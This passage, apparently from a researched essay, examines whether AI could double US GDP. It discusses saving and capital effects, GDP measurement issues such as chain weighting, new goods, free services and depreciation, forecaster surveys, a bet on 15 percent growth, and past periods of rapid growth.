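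Lower wages can also slowly reduce output by reducing saving. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save part of their wages for retirement, and those savings pay for the country's capital. As software lasts longer, firms need fewer programmers, wages fall and the young save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent but ends up 4.2 percent below where it started, with 65 percent less capital. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have time to react.

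Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, also finds that automation can lower both consumption and the capital stock when it makes old equipment obsolete, pushes people into less skilled work and benefits only a few owners. With larger productivity gains, less obsolescence and wider ownership, both rise. A rough comparison with US data puts the United States near the boundary between the two cases, but Bayraktar assumed several of the most important inputs instead of estimating them.

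Sending money to people who will spend it fixes weak demand, but it does little for a country that lacks the savings to build machines. Imas therefore favours a public investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen, as Alaska's does with its oil wealth. The fund would own part of the capital stock and keep investing, and its dividends would give people who had lost their wages money to spend. Citizens couldn't sell their stakes, so even those without a wage would keep a share of the profits.

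## Would official GDP record the gains?

Official statistics would record most of an AI boom if people bought more of what they already pay for, such as housing, medical care and travel. They would record much less if the gains came as very cheap software, free services or work that people do for themselves. Even so, measurement errors are unlikely to hide a doubling of output within the next decade. GDP can also overstate the gains because it doesn't subtract the cost of replacing worn-out chips and other equipment, so it could double while output minus that cost rose by much less.

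### How real GDP adds up different goods

Statisticians can't add haircuts to computers directly, so they weight each good by its share of total spending. The economist Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the basic rule:

growth of real output = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If restaurant meals make up 5 percent of spending and people buy 10 percent more of them, output rises by 0.5 percent.

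Spending shares change over time, so BEA calculates each year's growth twice, once with the previous year's prices and once with the current year's, and takes the geometric mean. It then multiplies the yearly results to form a chain-weighted index. According to BEA's *Chain-type indexes*, this removes the bias of fixed weights. People buy more of what has become cheaper, so fixed old prices give too much weight to the fastest-growing goods. BEA announced the switch in 1995, after finding that fixed weights had overstated growth in the expansion then under way.

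For example, suppose software makes up 10 percent of spending and becomes 90 percent cheaper than before, while the cost of producing everything else stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the equations of Korinek and colleagues give

new share = 0.10 × √0.1 / (0.10 × √0.1 + 0.90) = 0.034

People use 3.4 times as much software, but software now takes only 3.4 percent of their spending. At the start, 10 percent more software would have added 1 percent to GDP, but now it would add only a third of a percent. The table shows the same price fall two more times, on the assumption that workers and machines no longer needed for software produce other things.

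| Price of software | Share of spending | Real GDP, weights updated | Real GDP, original prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (at the start) | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.4% | 1.15 | 1.31 |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 1.21 | 2.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 1.23 | 4.50 |

After the second price fall, GDP more than doubles when measured at the original prices but rises by 21 percent with updated weights. The lower figure is the better guide to how much people have gained, because by then they would give up very little of anything else to get more software. Under BEA's current method, even free software would raise GDP by only 23 percent in this example, for the same reason that Baumol's cost disease limits growth.

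### Can a powerful technology disappear from GDP?

An opinion article in Gulf Times, *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, takes this reasoning further: "The more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP." Its example is a hypothetical drug in 2070 that gives everyone a healthy life of 100 years. If automated factories made the drug with cheap fusion power, it would cost almost nothing and so add almost nothing to world GDP. The article also cites economist Martin Feldstein's observation that smartphones had become thousands of times more powerful than the largest computers of the 1960s, while the telecoms sector's share of GDP had hardly changed.

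But a sector can raise GDP even as its share of GDP shrinks. In the software example, the first price fall adds 15 percent to output even though software's share drops by two thirds. Nearly half of the gain comes from other industries, which produce 7 percent more because they take on workers and machines that software no longer needs. Similarly, patients who no longer paid for hospital care would spend the money on other things, which former hospital staff could help produce. Healthier people could also work for longer.

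This reply is weaker if the displaced workers stay unemployed or if people use the time they save for leisure, which GDP leaves out. It also fails when competitors spend their savings on competing with each other. In the same article's example, a law firm that uses AI to search every precedent gains no lasting advantage if the opposing firm does the same. Both firms may bill more hours, but their clients are no better off, and most of the bills count as business costs, which add nothing to GDP.

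AI's share of the economy has grown so far. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that U.S. spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, while the price of AI output of a given quality fell by about 94 percent a year. Use grew even faster than the price fell, as one would expect when a technology is spreading to new tasks. But they assume that about half of the computing goes to research and training, much of which investors pay for in the hope of future sales. If customers' demand stops growing as fast as prices fall, AI's share will shrink. This is why Moll and Imas list continued high spending on automated products among the conditions for double-digit growth.

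### New goods can lower measured growth

Trammell describes a stranger problem, in which a new product lowers measured growth even though it makes people better off. In the example, an economy produces only food, and the amount grows by 5 percent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, and they also have music. But once music takes half of their spending, measured growth is only 3 percent, and it keeps falling towards 1 percent as they tire of more food and spend a larger share on music.

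If people later lost the quartets, they would have the same food as if nobody had invented them, but real GDP would be lower. The index therefore depends on the order of events as well as on what people end up with. Trammell traces the problem to people spending their money differently as they get richer, which better data collection can't fix. Countries with higher GDP are still usually better places to live, but the future with the fastest GDP growth isn't necessarily the best one.

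This could keep GDP growth modest even if machines did all the work. Anyone can already download unlimited copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but readers spend their money on new books. Trammell argues that technology could advance explosively without explosive GDP growth if each product became almost free only after people had moved on to newer ones.

The result requires new goods to grow more slowly than old ones, but some, such as computers and mobile phones, grew very quickly. Trammell suggests that new goods might often grow slowly because researchers have to divide their effort among more products and firms need experience before they can make a new product in large numbers. Both reasons are plausible, but AI could supply more researchers and help firms learn faster. New goods would also need to take a large share of spending before they slowed growth much, so the effect probably matters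 more over several decades than for a first doubling.

### Better AI at the same price

If a chatbot becomes twice as useful while its subscription stays at $20 a month, statisticians should in principle record twice as much output, which requires estimating how much the quality has improved. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, explain why BEA, where all three work, can't yet do this well for AI. Its detailed tables distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have no category devoted to AI, and government agencies collect no price data specifically on AI products. The three economists think the choice of prices could substantially affect measured growth in some areas, especially chip and server manufacturing.

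Korinek and McKelvey tried to measure the improvement themselves. They tracked the lowest price customers could pay for a given level of performance on standard tests, and adjusted for the longer answers models now give. For training, they used an earlier estimate that the computing needed to produce a model of a given quality falls by about two thirds each year. Combining these figures with the growth in computing, they found that AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent in both 2024 and 2025, while spending on the computing grew by about 140 percent a year.

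Those figures overstate what users gained. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe benefits little from its improved ability to prove theorems. Many people also use powerful models for simple jobs that older models could do.

Most AI is also an input to other products, so better price data for AI would often leave total GDP unchanged. Suppose an American law firm buys AI services and statisticians discover that those services have improved twice as fast as they thought. They would raise their estimate of what the AI industry produced and lower their estimate of the value the law firm added. Total GDP would rise only if they also found that the legal advice had become better or cheaper for its final buyers.

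Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the improvement in AI had passed into final products. They present these figures as an upper bound and don't claim that errors in measuring AI are large enough today to change headline growth materially. Earlier research on the internet similarly found that the statistics missed some of its benefits, but too few to explain why productivity growth had slowed.

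They expect AI to become easier to see in GDP if it starts replacing workers on a large scale. Today, a new model competes mainly with last year's model, so its price falls quickly. A system that could do an accountant's whole job would compete with the accountant, and its owner might charge closer to the accountant's fee. More AI output would then mean more revenue, and growth could show up in GDP quite suddenly. But this requires AI to stay scarce. If many companies offered equally good systems and had plenty of chips, competition would push the price down towards the cost of computing.

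### Free services and work at home

Many people use chatbots without paying. A free answer adds nothing to consumption in GDP, even if it saves someone an afternoon. Trammell describes a proposed measure called GDP-B (B for benefits), which would fill such gaps by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service. These amounts can be much larger than the service's revenue. BEA's *Digital Economy* lists free digital content among the agency's research topics, but official GDP doesn't include such survey values.

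GDP also leaves out most work that people do for themselves. A restaurant meal counts in full, but only the ingredients and other purchases count for a meal cooked at home. AI could move much more work out of the market. If a couple use a chatbot to write a simple will instead of paying a lawyer $1,000, measured consumption falls by $1,000, although they still have a will. GDP recovers if they spend the money on something else and the lawyer's time goes into producing it, but it still leaves out the value of the will.

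Korinek and colleagues assign no value to AI used in households, so their scenarios leave out this benefit too. *Counting AI*, published by the Brookings Institution, proposes new accounts that would separately record AI services, AI capital and how households use their time.

Unpaid housework can also become a paid service. If families paid a company for robots to cook and clean, GDP would rise by the full fee, even though many of the meals and clean rooms would have existed anyway. This would overstate growth, and the error could become large if household robots spread. Spending on protection has a similar effect. A family that buys AI software to block AI-generated scams adds to consumption, but is only trying to stay as safe as it was before.

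### Output that only replaces old chips

GDP is a gross measure, so it includes production that only makes up for wear and obsolescence. Net domestic product subtracts this depreciation and shows how much a country could consume without running down its capital. The difference matters more for AI than for most other investment because chips last only about four years.

Suppose the five largest technology firms kept investing at the rate that Wachter and Wachter estimate for 2027. Their $4.4 trillion of capital would eventually have to earn $1.7 trillion a year. Replacing old equipment would cost $1.1 trillion of that, leaving about $0.65 trillion. Gross earnings would equal more than 5 percent of today's GDP, but earnings after replacement costs would equal only about 2 percent.

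The same problem affects current spending. *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, from the investment firm Research Affiliates, estimates that only about $215 billion of the large cloud companies' projected $650 billion in 2026 capex would add to their capital if chips earned most of their return in the first three years. If equipment stayed useful for seven years, the share would be larger but still below 60 percent.

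A doubling of GDP could give people much less than twice as much to consume or save. Suppose the economy has $3.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, and annual depreciation rises from 5 to 10 percent of that capital as short-lived hardware replaces longer-lived assets. If GDP rises from 100 to 200, depreciation rises from 17.5 to 70. Net output, which is GDP minus depreciation, rises from 82.5 to 130, an increase of only 58 percent. For net output to double, GDP would have to grow to about two and a half times its starting level.

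That example is fairly extreme, because houses, roads and power lines would still make up much of the capital stock. Also, part of the depreciation is obsolescence. A four-year-old chip may still work, but it has lost value because new chips do more for the same money. Its replacement is better, so spending that only maintains the capital's dollar value can still increase the amount of computing.

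### Which errors matter for a doubling?

Official figures would understate growth because of free services, unrecorded quality improvements and AI used at home. The figures could miss a noticeable part of AI's benefits, but hardly a whole doubling. To equal today's GDP of about $30 trillion, the unrecorded benefits would have to average almost $90,000 a year for each person in the United States, including children. Benefits that large are conceivable if AI cures major diseases, but not from better chatbots alone.

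By contrast, depreciation and the shift of housework into the market make a doubling of GDP look like a larger gain than it is. Depreciation is the more predictable of the two, since it follows directly from building an economy around short-lived machines. Musk forecasts that the economy will double in size in five or six years, and people normally measure that size by GDP. Spending on replacement chips counts towards the doubling to the extent that they are produced in the United States, whereas a free medical diagnosis doesn't count, however much it is worth to the patient.

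## What do forecasters expect, and why do they disagree?

In the most detailed survey so far, the typical economist expected US GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year, which would double it in 28 years. Even if AI surpassed people at most kinds of work by 2030, the typical economist would expect a doubling to take about 20 years. Many people who build AI expect GDP to double within ten years. The two groups disagree partly about how capable AI will become and partly about how much very capable AI would do for the economy.

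### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of five groups: 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters are people whose past predictions were unusually accurate, and most of those surveyed placed in the top 2 percent of a tournament run by a US intelligence agency. The questions took eight hours on average. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished them, so those who did may not be typical.

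Each person estimated how likely three scenarios for AI in 2030 were. The table gives some of the examples that defined the scenarios.

| Scenario | Freelance software work | Science | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of one-day jobs | Reviews research like a good PhD student | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | AI does almost all five-day jobs | Automated laboratories quickly improve solar cells | Do dishes as fast as people | 47% |
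| Rapid | AI surpasses every freelancer | Years of research take months or days | Can help in any home or factory | 14% |

AI had to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people, but firms did not have to be using it. The forecasters predicted economic growth, first overall and then assuming each scenario came true. In the next table, the number in brackets is how many years GDP would take to double at the predicted growth rate. The company employees and policy researchers appear together as AI experts.

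| Group (median forecast) | Growth in 2025–29 | Growth in 2025–29 if AI progress is rapid | Growth in 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (28) | 3.3% (21) | 3.5% (20) |
| AI experts | 2.5% (28) | 3.7% (19) | 5.3% (13) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (28) | 3.7% (19) | 4.0% (18) |
| General public | 2.4% (29) | 3.5% (20) | 4.5% (16) |

If growth changed steadily between the two periods, GDP in the rapid scenario would reach twice its 2025 size by about 2046 on the economists' forecasts and by about 2042 on the AI experts'. For the late 2040s, the AI experts gave an 80 percent chance that annual growth in the rapid scenario would be between 2.3 and 9.3 percent. Even at 9.3 percent, GDP would take almost eight years to double, longer than Musk's five or six.

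### Why capable AI might add so little

The economists' most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of power and chips. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected people to use generative AI in only 24 percent of working hours in 2030, compared with about 3 percent in 2024.

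That seems low for AI that is as cheap and reliable as a person and better at most tasks. Such AI could also help with its own adoption, for instance by writing the software that connects it to a hospital's records, though licensing rules and liability questions would remain.

We can learn little about the effects of such AI from the forecasts for 2025 to 2029, because the rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030 and most of the extra growth could come later. The forecasts for the late 2040s are more informative, since AI would by then have been better than people at most tasks for about 15 years. But nobody asked about the years in between, so someone who expected GDP to double in the 2030s and growth then to fall back to 3.5 percent could have given the same answer as the median economist. The economists' written answers emphasize slow diffusion, which suggests that few of them expected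 this.

The survey may also have lowered the forecasts by displaying past growth rates prominently. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have stayed too close to those rates. The forecasters whose predictions for 2030 were in the top fifth paid less attention to the past and expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh the obstacles.

AI has also advanced quickly since the survey. The best agent scored 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index when the survey began and 41 percent in November 2026. Many of the forecasters might now consider the rapid scenario more likely, but this need not change their growth forecasts much. Members of another panel in February 2026 already considered rapid progress more likely, yet their economic forecasts were nearly the same.

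### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, starting with Acemoglu's 0.07. The other two are 18 and 30 percent. Most of the low estimates start from the tasks that AI can help with now or soon. The two high ones come from models in which machines eventually do all work.

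The high figures, from Korinek and Suh's model and Epoch AI's GATE, aren't quite forecasts either. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. The highest of the other estimates, 2.8 points, comes from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. In their scenario, AI makes the economy 18 percent more productive over a decade and also speeds up innovation, so output nearly doubles in 20 years.

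Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, sceptics and optimists would make similar forecasts if they agreed on how capable AI would become.

Karger and colleagues found the opposite among their economists. About 84 percent of the total variation in the forecasts of growth to 2030 was each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16 percent was disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent was disagreement about which scenario would happen.

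The last figure is so small because the economists expected rapid progress to raise growth by only about one percentage point compared with the other scenarios. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more, but raising the probability from 6.7 to 20 percent changes a growth forecast by only about 0.13 points. Their forecasts of growth in the rapid scenario differed much more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

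So the result depends partly on the economists' belief that rapid progress would have a modest effect. For someone who expected rapid progress to raise growth to 15 percent, the same change in probability would move the forecast by about 1.7 points, so disagreement about AI would matter a great deal.

Some of the disagreement that looks economic may also be about AI. One person might imagine systems that barely meet the definition of rapid progress, while another imagines systems far beyond it. Karger and colleagues accept this possibility but think it has little effect on their result, because the written answers suggest that people understood the scenarios broadly similarly. Those who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed better software and worse robots. The finding is convincing as it applies to economists, but it is weaker evidence about the gap between them and the most optimistic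 people in the AI industry, few of whom took part.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, yet they consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which would double GDP in 14 to 18 years, but they stress that this isn't a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. They are sceptics by the AI industry's standards, but their baseline is higher than any group in the survey expected before 2030, even with rapid AI progress.

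They accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. A version of the growth model that economists teach to undergraduates produces it once capital can replace labour. Their objection is that such models rely on five assumptions, all of which would have to hold in reality:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of spending more on personal services, scarce materials and other things that still need human work or physical inputs.
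- Somebody buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

Slow diffusion, weak links, limited saving and demand, and the time that experiments take are reasons to doubt four of these. Cyberattacks are a different obstacle because they could interrupt production even if everything else went well, but they would have to be very severe to slow growth much. In an economy that would otherwise grow by 15 percent, attacks would have to destroy about 4 percent of a year's output to bring growth down to 10 percent. That is as much as the whole country produces in 16 days. Attacks might do more lasting damage by making banks, hospitals and power companies afraid to give AI access to their systems.

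The five conditions may not all be necessary. In Korinek and Suh's model, a fully automated economy reaches 18 percent growth without faster research, although it has to invest more than half of its output. With faster research, it could grow as quickly while investing less. The conditions also depend on one another. AI that could automate research could probably do much other office work too, so the first and last conditions are more likely to hold together than two unrelated ones.

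### Why do people in AI companies expect more?

Moll and Imas also quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more within the coming decade, above Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent. They think these forecasts are so high mainly because people in AI companies see their own work changing quickly and assume that the rest of the economy will change in the same way. Some may also want to believe in rapid growth, or be too easily persuaded by the elegant mathematics of growth theory.

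*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey by Anthropic that fits the main explanation. Among the company's staff, 59 percent said that a task takes them a quarter of the usual time or less with AI, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

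A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports the growth rates that Anthropic's model of the economy produced from people's answers. The median answers of US adults implied growth of 5.4 percent in 2030, a rate that would double GDP in 13 years. The staff's median answers implied 17.1 percent, which would double it in a little over four years. The largest part of the gap came from different beliefs about how much time AI saves.

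This seems to support Cunningham's view, and the survey offers some further evidence. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. But the growth figures can't show whether Cunningham is right, because both groups' answers went through the same model, so only beliefs about AI could make the results differ. The model also produced 5.4 percent growth from the public's answers, more than twice what the public in the other survey predicted directly. The questions and dates were different, but this suggests that people expect more obstacles than the model includes.

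Anthropic's staff could still be right about AI. They use new models before others do, and many of them do programming, which may give an early indication of what will happen in other jobs. But their experience is a better guide to computer work than to nursing or construction. Many of them would also gain financially if AI transformed the economy.

### A bet on 15 percent growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a wager, agreed in August 2026, on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. William MacAskill, a philosopher, bet $10,000 that it will, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $25,000 each. Moll bet $40,000 that it won't, and Andrew Ho bet $200,000.

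The optimists win if, in any quarter through 2033, GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter a year or more earlier. A rebound from a recession doesn't count, because the comparison is with the earlier peak. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If the optimists win, the bet is settled as soon as BEA publishes the qualifying figure. The amounts at stake rise with inflation.

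The optimists stake one dollar for every four from the sceptics, so the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). The two sides have not agreed on that figure as an estimate. On average, the optimists gain if the chance is higher and the sceptics gain if it is lower. The optimists may need a chance somewhat above 20 percent to make the bet worthwhile, because any winnings would come when people were already much richer. That matters less for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to charity.

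The bet is about whether growth accelerates suddenly, not whether GDP doubles. The sceptics would lose the bet after one year of 15 percent growth, even if the economy then stopped growing. But they would still win if GDP per person doubled by the end of 2033 through steady growth of about 10 percent a year.

### The fastest growth on record

In BEA's annual figures, which begin in 1929, US output per person has grown by 15 percent or more in a year only during the Second World War. Total GDP grew by about 18 percent in 1941, 19 percent in 1942 and 17 percent in 1943. It nearly doubled between 1939 and 1944, without a technology that could replace human thought.

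But the war economy began with millions of people out of work. About one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, compared with one in 25 today. The government bought the additional output, spending about 40 percent of GDP on the war at the peak, and rationing limited what families could consume. These measures solved the problems of demand and saving, but few voters would accept them in peacetime. Much of the output was weapons, and GDP fell by more than a tenth in 1946 after the government stopped buying them.

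Rapid growth has lasted much longer in East Asia. China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year for three decades after 1980, doubling roughly every seven years. Japan and South Korea had similar booms earlier. GATE's developers, whom Cunningham quotes, note that the 12 percent growth in one of their more cautious simulations is about the same as East Asia's fastest rates. These booms show that a country can build houses, factories and power stations fast enough to support double-digit growth.

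These countries are a limited guide to the United States because they were catching up. They could buy machines and copy methods that richer countries had already developed, and millions of people moved from farms to much more productive factory jobs. The United States already uses most of the best technology available, so AI would have to provide new methods as well as new workers. China also invested a far larger share of its output than the United States does.

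People who expect explosive growth also point to longer periods of history. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu argues that it is normal for growth to accelerate. Farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers, and industrial economies have grown much faster than farming societies. This pattern is hard to turn into a forecast, because the result depends on whether AI multiplies the growth rate or adds to it. Suppose world growth rose from 0.1 percent a year before the Industrial Revolution to 3 percent in recent decades, which is a 30-fold increase, or 2.9 percentage points. If AI multiplied growth by 30 again, the world economy would grow by 90 percent a year. If it added another 2.9 points, growth would be about 6 percent, and GDP would take 12 years to double.

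Besiroglu is less certain than the argument might suggest. Karger and colleagues report that, in a joint paper, he and Erdil put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent, even if AI arrives that can replace most human labour.

Earlier accelerations were also gradual. In the Marginal Revolution blog post *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that daily life changed completely in the fifty years after 1870 as electricity, cars and consumer goods spread, but he knew of no extreme figures for GDP or productivity growth in that period. He was responding to Mohammad Bavarian, an OpenAI researcher who thought in September 2022 that US growth could rise from 2 or 3 percent to more than 20 percent within ten years. Four of those years have passed, and growth would have to increase about eightfold in the remaining six to reach 20 percent.
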